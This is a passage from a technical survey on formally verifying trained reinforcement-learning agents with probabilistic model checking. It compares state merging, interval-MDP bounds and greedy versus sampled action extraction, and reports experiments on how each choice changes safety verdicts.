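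Some of these distinctions may not matter for the requirement being checked. Katoen and colleagues also use a version of bisimulation fitted to the formula in question. For a requirement without a step limit, this version merges all states from which failure is certain into one. The robot on the icy ring eventually falls with probability 1 from every square, so the whole ring merges into one state. With a step limit, the 100 squares stay separate because a certain fall may come too late to count.

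Katoen and colleagues measured how much merging states reduced model size and checking time on standard test models. A model of Crowds, a protocol for anonymous communication, shrank from 2,464,168 states to 221, and minimising and checking together took about a fifth of the time needed to check the original. A model of a leader election protocol shrank from 196,622 states to 10, but this saved no time. These models contain many interchangeable participants, whereas a neural network's action probabilities usually differ at least slightly from one state to the next, so the chain of a sampling agent may contain few exact matches. Greedy extraction probably leaves more exact matches, because it ignores score differences that do not change the best action.

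It also matters whether states are merged before or after the network is queried. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives the usual definition for MDPs, which lets two states merge only if every action brings the same immediate reward and the same probabilities of moving into each class from both. Two sound planks could pass this test even if the agent has learned to step off one and stay on the other. Merging them before querying the network would hide the difference. Building the induced chain first and merging afterwards is safer. It can also allow more mergers, because differences between states no longer count if they arise only under actions the agent never takes.

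If the model still has open choices, bisimulation remains sufficient but can be stricter than necessary. *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* gives an example in which bisimulation separates two states that satisfy the same PCTL formulas.

Exact equality is also fragile when the probabilities are estimates. Two fair coins tossed forever are bisimilar, but if one has even a slight bias, the long-run share of heads will almost surely distinguish them. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, define a relation stricter than bisimilarity to handle such abrupt changes. Fatmi and Kiefer (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, prove that this relation holds for exactly those pairs of states whose behaviour stays close under every sufficiently small change in the transition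 probabilities.

Small differences between merged states matter less when there is a step limit. Suppose any two states merged together have the same labels, and their next classes can be coupled to agree with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then, by the coupling argument used for softmax and greedy agents, the failure probabilities of the original and averaged chains within $k$ steps differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^k$, the same bound as for cut-offs. For the two planks $\delta$ is 1, so the bound is useless because it is also 1.

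### Mergers built to preserve reward

Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly merged states to find a good policy faster, rather than to verify a trained agent. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) notes that methods of merging differ mainly in which information they treat as important. In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman arranged five criteria for merging states in a hierarchy that researchers still use. Walsh, Li and Littman summarise it in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, and Abel gives the full definitions.

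| Merged states must share | Is the best policy of the merged model optimal in the original? |
|---|---|
| Each action's reward and its probabilities of leading to each merged group | yes |
| Each action's Q-value under every policy | yes |
| Each action's Q-value under optimal behaviour | yes |
| The best action and its value | yes |
| The best action only | not always |

A merger that meets one criterion also meets all those below it, so the lower rows allow smaller models. Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world that has two position variables, X and Y, and a colour and a counter that the agent can change at a cost. If merged states must have equal optimal Q-values, the model has to keep X, Y and the colour. If they must share only the best action and its value, X and Y are enough. If they must share only the best action, X is enough, but planning with X alone gives a suboptimal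 policy.

These guarantees are about reward, and a safety requirement may depend on information that merging states discards. If the grid world had an alarm that went off at a certain colour, a model with only X and Y could not represent the alarm, though it would still yield an optimal policy.

Suppose that crossing plank $m_2$ saves time worth 10 points and falling costs 10 points, while crossing plank $m_1$ earns nothing. The robot has only one action on each plank, and neither the dock nor the fallen state brings further reward. All five criteria then allow the modeller to merge $m_1$ with $m_2$. Even the first does, because it compares rewards but not labels. It therefore also allows merging the dock with the fallen state. Requiring merged states to have equal labels prevents both merges under the first criterion and turns it into a bisimulation for MDPs. The other four still allow merging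 the planks, because the planks have equal values and the same best action.

Values do measure safety in the special case where the reward is −1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and later rewards are not discounted. A Q-value is then the negative of the probability of failure. But the third, fourth and fifth criteria refer to optimal behaviour, which here means the behaviour that minimises failure. The trained agent may behave differently, so two states that are equally safe under the optimal policy can differ in safety under the agent's policy.

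Abel also covers mergers of states that are only nearly alike. If optimal Q-values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ within each group, the merged model can still represent a policy whose loss of value is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this is $20{,}000\,\varepsilon R_{\max}$. A related criterion in Abel's thesis merges states with similar softmax probabilities. That could join a calm square to a windy one where the robot is just as likely to choose "stay on path", although the same choice carries different risks.

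### Bounding everything a merged state can do

If exact mergers are too rare and value-based ones unsafe, the modeller can merge more states and compute bounds on the result. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) applies this approach to agents that act deterministically in a continuous space. Each abstract state is a box of concrete states. The program splits the box into parts where the network always picks the same action, and each part becomes one nondeterministic choice in an MDP. The probabilities come from faults, such as an action that sometimes executes twice.

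A sampling agent is harder to model in this way because its action probabilities can vary from point to point within a box. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore uses an interval MDP. For each abstract state, available choice and successor, an interval MDP gives either a probability of 0 or an interval that contains the probability. The checker may pick any choice, and any probabilities within the intervals that add up to 1.

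The construction starts with the environment. Let $E(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The modeller needs an abstract version $\hat E$ that misses nothing: for every concrete state $s$ in an abstract state $\hat s$, the result $E(s,a)$ must lie inside $\hat E(\hat s,a)$. The policy needs a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$ with

$$L(\hat s,a) \leq \pi(a \mid s) \leq U(\hat s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in } \hat s.$$

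The modeller then divides $\hat s$ into parts $\hat s_1, \dots, \hat s_m$ and makes each part an open choice. Under choice $j$, the probability of moving to $\hat s'$ lies between the sum of the lower bounds $L(\hat s_j,a)$ and the sum of the upper bounds $U(\hat s_j,a)$, both taken over the actions $a$ for which $\hat E(\hat s_j,a) = \hat s'$. An abstract state counts as failed if any concrete state in it has failed.

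Bacci and Parker prove that the maximum failure probability in this model is never below the true one. If $F_k(s)$ is the true probability of failing within $k$ steps and $M_k(\hat s)$ is the maximum in the interval MDP, then

$$F_k(s) \leq M_k(\hat s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in } \hat s.$$

The proof goes step by step, like the one for bisimulation. With no steps left, the inequality follows from the labelling rule. For $k$ steps, pick the choice $j$ whose part contains $s$, and give each action the probability that the agent really assigns to it in $s$. These probabilities lie within the intervals and add up to 1, so the checker may use them. Each action leads to a concrete state inside the corresponding abstract successor, whose maximum over $k-1$ steps is at least as high as the true value. The weighted sum is therefore at least $F_k(s)$, and the maximum over all choices can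 only be higher. (The printed proof uses all the upper bounds at once, which may add up to more than 1. Using the agent's own probabilities closes this gap.)

### Bounds on softmax probabilities

Write $z_i$ for the network's score for action $a_i$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $\exp(z_j)$ gives

$$\pi(a_j \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{i \neq j} \exp(z_i-z_j)}.$$

The probability of an action rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises. If each score $z_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$ throughout the abstract state, the probability is therefore highest when the action's own score is at its highest and all the others are at their lowest:

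$$U(\hat s,a_j) = \frac{\exp(u_j)}{\exp(u_j)+\sum_{i \neq j} \exp(l_i)}.$$

Swapping $l$ and $u$ gives the lower bound. The formula in the 2022 paper has $1-l_i$ in place of $l_i$, apparently by mistake. For the original patrol robot, with exact scores of 5 and 0, that formula would give an upper bound of 0.982 on the probability of staying, which is below the true value of 0.993.

Bacci and Parker find $l_i$ and $u_i$ using mixed-integer linear programming, a kind of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. The networks they study consist of weighted sums and units that output the larger of their input and zero. A whole-number variable records which of the two each unit outputs, and the rest of the problem is linear. Two optimisations per action give the lowest and highest scores.

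### One-sided verdicts and refinement

If the maximum failure probability is within the limit, the theorem proves that the modelled agent is safe from every start the model covers. If it exceeds the limit, the agent may still be safe, so the two verdicts of such a method are "shown safe" and "not shown safe". For example, the maximum from entrance A is 1 because the merged model allows a run that steps onto the good plank and then falls from the rotten one, which no real run does.

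Refinement, which divides the abstract states more finely, can turn the second verdict into the first. For the planks, a single split is enough. The bounds narrow more gradually for a better-trained patrol robot that samples its actions at a temperature of 1. Its position on the path is a number $x$ from 0 to 1, its score for staying is $10+2x$ and its score for stepping off is $2x$. The score for staying is always 10 higher, so the true probability of a fall within 100 steps is 0.0045, which meets the limit of 0.01.

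If the whole path is one abstract state, the score for staying can be as low as 10 and the score for stepping off as high as 2. The bound combines these two extremes, although they occur at opposite ends of the path, and so works with a lead of only 8. Shorter pieces leave less room for this error:

| Pieces of path | Lead used in the bound | Bound on a fall within 100 steps | Verdict (limit 0.01) |
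|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.033 | not shown safe |
| 2 | 9 | 0.012 | not shown safe |
| 4 | 9.5 | 0.0075 | shown safe |

More pieces mean more states and more optimisations, so refinement programs are designed to split only where it helps. The 2020 method splits the starting regions whose bound still exceeds the limit, and it stops when none remain or when the pieces reach a minimum size. The 2022 method splits an abstract state until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen amount within any piece. It first samples 1,000 points. The spread among these can't exceed the true spread, so if it is already too wide, the program splits the state without an exact calculation. Bacci and Parker's measured bounds varied considerably with the shape of the pieces and the permitted spread.

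If an agent's true failure probability exceeds the limit, refinement cannot show that the agent is safe. But repeated "not shown safe" results do not prove that the probability exceeds the limit, and the low ends of the intervals do not automatically prove it either. Bacci and Parker compute a figure using the worst open choice and the lowest probabilities, but they warn that it is not necessarily a lower bound, because the real agent may not be in the worst part of the abstract state. A true lower bound would also have to minimise over the choices, and count an abstract state as failed only if every concrete state in it has failed.

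The modeller can confirm a failure more directly by picking one concrete starting state from a region that refinement has not cleared and calculating its exact probability of failure within $k$ steps. An ordinary Markov chain is enough for this because, as the 2020 paper points out, a single concrete start leads to only finitely many states in $k$ steps. If the probability exceeds the limit, the modelled agent fails the requirement.

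### What soundness assumes about the environment

The theorem compares two models, and $E$ is part of both. In the 2020 paper, Bacci and Parker state that they assume the environment model "to be known". In the 2022 version, they also leave out noise in the agent's perception and in the environment's response, though they note that the model could include other chance events with finitely many outcomes. The theorem therefore does not narrow the model gap. If $E$ leaves out the wind, "shown safe" holds only for a path without wind.

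The abstract environment $\hat E$ can partly solve this problem. If a modeller knows only that a gust moves the robot by at most 5 centimetres, they can enlarge every abstract successor to include all positions within that distance. The proof still works because it only requires the real successor to lie inside the abstract one. The guarantee then covers any pattern of gusts up to that strength, but the bounds are higher. The modeller still needs measurements to justify the 5-centimetre limit.

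### The case for averaged models

An averaged model gives an estimate where an over-approximation may give only a range from 0 to 1. Abel describes the averaged model of a simple hallway as wrong but potentially useful. An estimate may be all an engineer needs to compare two designs or find the riskiest part of a route.

Averaged models are also small, which makes them easier to learn and to check. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare, 2018) studies an agent that explores using a merged model. It bounds the number of steps on which the agent acts poorly, and this bound grows with the square of the number of abstract states. For the same target accuracy, a model with a tenth of the states therefore lowers the bound a hundredfold.

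With the right weights, an averaged model can be exact. Suppose every run eventually ends in failure or safety, and the model keeps these two outcomes separate from all other states. If each state is weighted by its share of the expected visits to its group, the merged chain has the same expected number of visits to each group as the original, and the same expected number of moves from each group into failure. A run can enter failure only once, so the merged chain gives the correct probability of eventual failure, averaged over the starts. If the patrol robot uses each entrance half the time, it falls in half of all runs, so 0.5 is the correct probability averaged over the entrances.

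Using this result requires knowing the visit shares, and computing them exactly means solving the large chain that the merger was supposed to avoid. Recorded runs can supply estimates, but only for one policy and one mix of starts. If the robot later starts at B nine times out of ten, it falls in 90% of runs, while the old model still gives a fall probability of 0.5. An owner who requires every start to be safe also needs a result for each start rather than an average.

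The result can fail when there is a step limit, even if the weights are right. Suppose the robot crosses three squares in a row and always falls from the third, at step three. It visits each square once per run, so the three squares get equal weight, and the merged square leads to a fall with probability one third at every step. The true probability of a fall within two steps is 0, but the model gives 0.56. Within three steps the true probability is 1, but the model gives 0.70, so a check that the probability is at most 0.8 would pass a robot that is certain to fall. The merged square doesn't record how far the robot has come, and no choice of weights can restore that information.

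Merging states can lead to a worse policy even when the states are nearly equal. Ali Taïga and colleagues prove that for any permitted difference in rewards and transition probabilities, however small, there is an MDP in which the merged model's best policy is worse than the original's. The loss may be small, but its size can't be determined from the merged model alone.

An averaged model can support a safety verdict if it comes with a proven limit on its error. The $\delta$ bound for nearly bisimilar states is one such limit, and researchers have proved others for models that a network learns. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) notes that the conditions for exact merging are well known but that formal error bounds for inexact merging have received little study. It derives bounds for a broad class of reductions, including ones in which an original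 state contributes to several abstract states. If the averaged model gives a failure probability of 0.004 and the proven error is at most 0.003, the true probability is at most 0.007, and the agent meets a limit of 0.01. If the error could be as large as 0.02, the true probability could be as high as 0.024, so the same estimate would not show whether the agent meets the limit.

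## Experiments that change how the agent's actions are modelled

Few published studies check the same trained network under more than one model of its actions. The clearest comparison is by Gross and Spieker (2024), who trained three agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm whose networks output a probability for every action. For each requirement, they built three models: a greedy chain, a sampled chain that uses the network's probabilities, and the whole MDP without the agent.

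### One network, three models

The agents play in small versions of familiar test environments. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall from above. In Avoidance, an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. Storm computed these probabilities:

| Event | Greedy chain | Sampled chain | Whole MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaching the other side | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
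| Freeway: turning back after entering the road | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber: ever colliding | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoidance: colliding within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |

The figures for the whole MDP are maxima over all policies. The maximum is the worst case for a collision and the best case for crossing the road. The maximum probability of crossing is 1.0, but the trained agent crosses with probability 0.7, so treating the maximum as the agent's own result would wrongly pass it on a requirement of at least 0.9. Gross and Spieker call these figures bounds that do not reflect the agent's performance.

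With a collision limit of 0.01, the Crazy Climber agent passes when modelled as a greedy chain and fails when modelled as a sampled chain. The network, environment and requirement are the same in both checks, so the verdict changes only because the chain is extracted differently. The difference is as large as possible, with a collision probability of 0 in the greedy chain and 1 in the sampled chain.

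The 1.0 results from applying a requirement with no step limit to the policy's support, so it is weak evidence of how well the agent climbs. Near the end of training, while sampling its actions, the agent earned an average reward of about 76 per episode, with each level climbed worth one point. Gross and Spieker report neither a collision probability over a fixed number of steps nor the average time to a collision.

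The Avoidance requirement does have a step limit, and there the two chains agree to two decimal places. The coupling bound guarantees agreement to within 0.01 over 100 steps only if the agent takes non-greedy actions with probability at most about 0.0001 in every state, which is unlikely for a PPO agent. The state counts suggest another explanation, that the greedy agent never leaves its starting square. The sampled chain has 15,625 states (25 × 25 × 25), which fits three movers on a grid of 25 squares, while the greedy chain has 625 (25 × 25), which fits two. If so, standing still and moving about are equally dangerous here, and the obstacles largely determine the result.

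The two Freeway results also agree, although they have no step limit. A run ends with a crossing or a collision, so the sampling agent does not have unlimited time to make a mistake.

### The price of a sampled chain

Sampling also makes the model larger and slower to build:

| Requirement | Greedy: states (seconds) | Sampled: states (seconds) | Whole MDP: states (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, other side | 123 (2.5) | 496 (11) | 496 (0.06) |
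| Freeway, turning back | 21 (0.5) | 272 (6) | 272 (0.07) |
| Crazy Climber | 8,192 (146) | 40,960 (1,313) | 40,960 (0.4) |
| Avoidance | 625 (1.5) | 15,625 (1,325) | 15,625 (2.0) |

In all four rows, the sampled chain has as many states as the whole MDP. It has between 28% and 42% fewer transitions, probably because several actions can lead to the same next state and the chain adds their probabilities into one transition. Building the model takes almost all the time. The whole MDP is quick to build because the tool never queries a network, whereas for the sampled chain it must query one in every reachable state.

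Greedy extraction can therefore make a check feasible when sampling would not. In the March 2026 study of platelet stocks, Gross and colleagues trained a PPO network that chooses among 31 order sizes for a blood bank. The greedy chain has 5,209 states, against 1,684,220 in the whole MDP. Storm computed a probability of 0.029 that the bank runs out of platelets within 200 steps, and 0.0105 that its store fills up. At the speeds Gross and Spieker recorded on the same type of processor, a sampled chain as large as the whole MDP would take very roughly 15 to 40 hours to build. However, the 0.029 figure would be wrong if the blood bank's software sampled its orders.

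### Comparing a policy with the best and worst possible

When the whole MDP is small enough to check, the minimum and maximum probabilities over all its policies show how much the extraction could change the result. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) reports both for a model of intensive care derived from about 17,000 patient records, with 717 states and 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. A patient survives with probability 0.633 under the worst possible policy and 0.8751 under the best.

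Gross then trained a PPO network, starting from examples of optimal treatment, and checked it with one action per state. Its survival probability was 0.8751, equal to the optimum. A sampled version of the network must also lie between 0.633 and 0.8751. It would pass a requirement of at least 0.6 and fail one of at least 0.9, just as the greedy version does. For a requirement of 0.8, the greedy result does not settle the matter, and someone would have to build the sampled chain. That would be cheap here, because the greedy chain already contains all 717 states. (Gross warns that the model is a benchmark and should not guide treatment.)

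A designer can also remove the dependence on extraction by permitting only safe actions. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, trained an agent to switch between controllers for a small four-rotor aircraft. They prove that each controller keeps the aircraft within a safe set of states if the assumptions about its dynamics hold. They simulated the agent acting greedily, exploring occasionally, and choosing at random among the permitted controllers, and saw no unsafe run in 40 rollouts. Forty safe runs alone would be compatible with a failure probability of up to about 7%, so the safety claim depends on the proof.

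In weight-space programming, a large language model writes the weights of a small policy network as numbers, without any training. In a November 2026 study of the technique, Gross had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each write three networks for each of three environments. He checked every network in COOL-MC with greedy action selection and compared the policies only with the optimum.

| Environment | States in the MDP | Best possible probability of success | Networks that reached it |
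|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: reach the goal | 17 | 0.822 | 6 of 6 |
| Transporter: complete two jobs | 8,560 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Stock Market: reach a capital of 50 | 14,551 | 1 | 6 of 6 |

Two of the transporter networks reached the optimum even though their highest-scoring action was optimal in only 39% of the states. Gross explains that the suboptimal choices occur in states where they do not affect the result. COOL-MC's replacement of unavailable actions may also contribute, because these actions count as wrong in the accuracy figure and the language model's prompt described the replacement.

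The opposite happened with a stricter requirement, under which the taxi had to complete both jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel. One network met it with probability 1. Gross then had the language model correct the network's mistakes, which raised the share of states where it chose an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. Another round of corrections, in which the language model was given the checker's result, restored it to 1. Every transporter result in the study is 0 or 1, as expected if a greedy taxi follows a single route, because one wrong action can then decide the outcome. A taxi that sampled its actions could have produced values in between.

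### Language models with fixed seeds

A language model usually draws its words at random. In their October 2025 study, Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds because Ollama, the program that ran the models, gave no access to the word probabilities that a sampled chain needs. They tested five small open models and compared them with agents trained by deep Q-learning, a method that learns Q-values with a neural network. The table gives probabilities of failure:

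| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water on Frozen Lake | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep Q-learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The taxi results are all 0 or 1 because the chains contain no chance events. Four of the five chains have 11 states and 11 transitions, so the taxi follows one fixed route. The DeepSeek chain has only six states, and DeepSeek gave two unusable replies while the tool was building it. The parser's default action may therefore have determined part of the route, and perhaps the verdict.

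Mistral's perfect safety on Frozen Lake also depends on treating Mistral as deterministic. The lake is a 4-by-4 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, so any route to the goal visits at least seven squares, and Mistral's chain, which has only four states, cannot reach it. A model that always answered "up" would produce exactly this chain, sliding along the top row forever with ten possible transitions. If it instead gave a different answer once in a thousand visits to the top row, and always answered "up" in the other rows, it would sometimes slip down to the second row, which has two holes, and would eventually fall into one with probability 1.

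Extraction with a fixed seed differs from both greedy and sampled extraction. The agent draws one reply to each prompt at random, which may not be the most probable reply, and repeats it on every visit to that state. At a temperature of 1, a patrol robot with a fixed seed would keep repeating its first draw, so about one seed in 149 would give a robot that falls immediately, and the rest would give one that never falls. A modeller who tried one seed would almost certainly compute a fall probability of 0, whereas a robot that draws afresh at each step would have a 0.49 probability of falling within 100 steps.

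Fixing the seeds may not make the deployed model's outputs repeatable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points to evidence that outputs can differ between runs even with fixed seeds and a temperature of zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains one cause. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the scores slightly. This can change the greedy choice when two actions nearly tie. Engineers can prevent this by making the calculation independent of batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab did so and obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one model, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. Gross and colleagues ran their models on their own machine, where batching is less of a concern than on a shared server.

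### Cutting off improbable words

If the word probabilities are available, a modeller can build a sampled chain of the text itself. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) did this in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* by treating each possible text so far as a state and each next token (a word or part of one) as a branch. Because a model can choose from thousands of tokens, they kept only the most probable ones, up to a chosen total probability or a maximum number, and sent the rest to a separate end state.

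They varied this cut-off for one model, Gemma-2B, which added two tokens to the prompt "The player won because". The event they checked was the text leaning towards male terms.

| Total probability kept | Maximum number of tokens | States | Seconds to build | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 32,000 | 9,637 | 637 | 0.005 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 911 | 35 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 499 | 29 | 0.004 |

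The smallest model has about a twentieth as many states as the largest and gives nearly the same answer, although one would meet a limit of 0.0045 and the other would not. All three figures are lower bounds, because discarded text counts as not leaning towards male terms. The first setting can discard up to 10% of the probability at each token, or 19% over two tokens, so the true probability could be as high as 0.195. In their main comparison of gender bias, Gross and colleagues kept a total probability of 0.8 at each of five tokens, which can discard 67% or more overall.

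### Noise added to the policy

Some hardware changes the action probabilities after training. In a quantum policy, a circuit with adjustable gates replaces the neural network, and measuring the circuit yields the action. Imperfect gates add noise that distorts the probabilities. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, from December 2025, checks the same trained circuits with and without simulated noise.

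Without noise, the quantum agents did slightly worse than conventional ones trained for the same number of rounds. They reached the goal with probability 0.621 against 0.7 in Freeway, 0.03 against 0.04 in Frozen Lake, and 0.437 against 0.45 in Ski, a small navigation task. On Frozen Lake, the quantum agent was also twice as likely to fall into one particular hole after keeping to the top row (0.124 against 0.061). In each task, the two agents' Markov chains have the same states and transitions (496 states in Freeway, 17 in Frozen Lake and 7 in Ski for reaching the goal), because both kinds of agent give every action a nonzero probability.

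Most noise made the agents less successful. Depolarising noise, which pushes the circuit towards complete randomness, reduced success the most. In Ski, however, a small amount of amplitude damping (gradual energy loss) raised the quantum agent's success to 27% above the conventional agent's 0.45, or about 0.57 if the increase is relative. The noiseless model would therefore fail a requirement of at least 0.5, while the slightly noisy one would meet it.

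The Ski chain also shows how much risk of failure a greedy model could leave out. Its 7 states and 12 transitions are consistent with a run of five decisions, where the right action moves the agent one step on and the wrong one makes it crash. The probability of success is then the product of five probabilities, so a value of 0.45 corresponds to choosing correctly about 85% of the time at each step. An agent with those probabilities would always succeed if it acted greedily, because the right action would be the most probable one at every step. This result is calculated, as the study reports no greedy chain.

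The noisy models are exact only if the assumed noise matches the hardware. On a physical device the noise is partly unknown, and the study describes its models as idealised in that case.

Noise also matters for agents that use it only in training. Montenegro and colleagues trained control policies with different amounts of noise, then switched the noise off and compared costs and performance in simulation. The more noise there had been, the more the costs changed. Performance also changed more with more noise when the noise acted on the actions. When it acted on the policy's parameters, performance followed this pattern only for policies that performed reasonably well. These experiments measure averages rather than failure probabilities, but they vary the amount of noise, whereas Gross and Spieker compare only two extractions.

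### How often the choice matters

If the verdict reverses when only the method of extracting actions from the policy changes, that method caused the reversal. One such case is enough to show that an agent that passes verification when modelled as greedy can fail when it samples its actions.

The same evidence is far too limited to show how often such reversals happen. Gross and Spieker found one reversal in four comparisons, and two of the four concern the same Freeway agent. Even if the four were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of reversals would run from below 1% to about 81%. They trained each agent with a single random seed, so another training run might have given a different result. The checker could handle only small, discrete environments, and reversals might be more or less common in larger ones. Most of the later studies also come from Gross and his co-authors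 and use the same tool.

There is even less evidence for language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, includes only one study that treats safety probabilistically and none that checks an agent's plans against PCTL requirements the way PRISM does.

Some researchers had both models but did not compare them. In *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods*, Raviv and colleagues (2023) used the greedy version of a Frozen Lake agent to find runs that miss the goal, fed those runs back into training, and computed the agent's probability of success with PRISM. They report how much the extra training helped, but not whether the two models would have given different verdicts. The platelet, sepsis and bridge studies of 2026 could provide further comparisons without new training, since PPO networks already output the probabilities that a sampled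 chain needs.

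## Experiments that change how finely states are divided

Dividing an agent's states differently can also change the verdict, even when its action probabilities stay the same. Bacci and Parker (2022) measured this effect on three control tasks. They trained an agent for each task with PPO and let it sample its actions. They then built several interval MDPs for each task and computed an upper bound on the probability of failure from the worst starting state.

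### Twelve bounds for cruise control

In the cruise-control task, the agent controls a car that follows another driving at a constant 28 metres per second. At each step the agent either accelerates or brakes, always at the same rate. Its car starts 3 to 10 metres behind the lead car, at 26 to 32 metres per second, and the agent fails if it overtakes the lead car within seven steps.

Bacci and Parker varied the shape of the abstract states. A rectangle limits each variable separately, while an octagon also limits sums and differences of variables. A general polyhedron can have sides at other angles, which they chose to follow the lines along which the network's preferences change.

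They also limited the spread of each action's probability within an abstract state to either 0.5 or 0.33. Finally, they switched merging on or off. As the program follows the agent forward in time, it sometimes produces an abstract state that lies entirely inside one it has already visited. With merging on, it reuses the earlier state instead of adding the new one.

The table gives the bound on the failure probability, with the runtime in minutes in brackets:

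| Shape | Spread 0.5, merging | Spread 0.33, merging | Spread 0.5, no merging | Spread 0.33, no merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.62 (29) | 0.084 (85) | 0.17 (64) | 0.040 (176) |
| Octagons | 0.12 (30) | 0.078 (60) | 0.12 (52) | 0.031 (152) |
| General polyhedra | 0.53 (34) | 0.47 (70) | 0.16 (48) | 0.038 (113) |

If the requirement is a failure probability of at most 0.1, five of the twelve models show that the agent meets it and seven do not. All twelve bounds can still be true at once. By the theorem on interval MDPs, each one says only that the true probability is no higher than a certain figure, and a probability of at most 0.031 is also at most 0.62. One successful model is therefore enough to pass the agent, whatever the other eleven give. (This assumes that the program used the correct softmax bound and not the faulty formula printed in the paper.)

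The agent would pass under only one of the twelve models with a limit of 0.035, and under none with a limit of 0.03. Exact calculations from single starting states would take little computation, because two actions over seven steps give at most 128 sequences. Bacci and Parker do not report any such calculations, so it is unclear how much of the 0.031 is real risk.

### Why the bounds differ

Reducing the permitted spread lowered the bound in all six comparisons. Turning off merging lowered it in five and left it at 0.12 in the sixth. Merging raises the bound because the old abstract state is at least as large as the one it replaces. The old state may include positions and speeds that the car cannot have at that point in the run, and the checker has to allow for them.

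Octagons gave the lowest bound in every column. To see how they can help, suppose the lead car is between 50 and 60 metres along the road and the following car is always exactly 5 metres behind it. A rectangle records only a separate range for each car, which for the following car is 45 to 55 metres. It therefore includes a case in which the lead car is at 50 metres and the following car is at 55, which counts as a failure. An octagon can also record that the difference is 5 metres, which rules this case out.

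General polyhedra did worse than octagons in all four columns, even though they can describe everything that octagons can if they have enough sides. With merging and a spread of 0.33, their bound was 0.47, against 0.078 for octagons and 0.084 for rectangles. Bacci and Parker hypothesize that these shapes group large areas of the state space, which eventually overlap with the unsafe region. Because the sides follow the network's preferences, a large piece can satisfy the limit on the spread, and the program then doesn't split it. The agent behaves in much the same way throughout such a piece, but the car's position can vary widely. If any point in the piece is unsafe, the whole piece counts as failed.

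The results without merging fit this explanation. A large piece can absorb many later ones when merging is on. Without merging, the general polyhedra almost caught up with the best shape, at 0.038 against 0.031. They were also slightly better than rectangles and faster than both other shapes.

### What a tighter bound costs

In about half an hour of computing, the engineer could get a bound of 0.62 with rectangles or 0.12 with octagons. The quickest model to meet the limit of 0.1 took an hour. Lowering the bound to 0.038 took 113 minutes, and the best bound, 0.031, took 152. Extra time did not always lower the bound. Octagons with a spread of 0.5 gave 0.12 in 30 minutes with merging and in 52 minutes without it.

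Most of the time went into building the model rather than checking it. When Bacci and Parker reduced the spread from 0.5 to 0.33 without merging, the number of rectangles rose from 3,981 to 11,334. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) gives a toy example of the same problem, in which the number of abstract states grows exponentially as the permitted spread shrinks.

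A better shape can save more than a finer division. In the bouncing-ball task, the agent can hit a ball downwards with a paddle or leave it alone. The ball loses 10% of its energy at each bounce, and the agent fails if the ball stops bouncing within 20 steps. For starting heights from 5 to 9 and speeds from −1 to 1, the models with a spread of 0.1 gave these results:

| Shape | Merging | States in the model | Bound on failure | Minutes |
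|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Rectangles | no | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Octagons | yes | 6,273 | 0.0 | 33 |
| Octagons | no | 16,837 | 0.0 | 111 |

The analysis with octagons proves that the agent never fails within 20 steps, so the 0.63 comes entirely from the abstraction. Some rectangles were so large that they contained most of the other states the agent visited, and they eventually overlapped with the unsafe region. Without merging, rectangles came close to the right answer, but the model had almost four times as many states as the smaller octagon model and took nearly three times as long.

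The size of the starting region also matters. When Bacci and Parker restricted the initial speed to between −0.1 and 0, a twentieth of the original range, they proved the agent safe in one minute using rectangles with merging. An engineer limited to rectangles might therefore do better by dividing the starting region into narrow strips and checking each separately.

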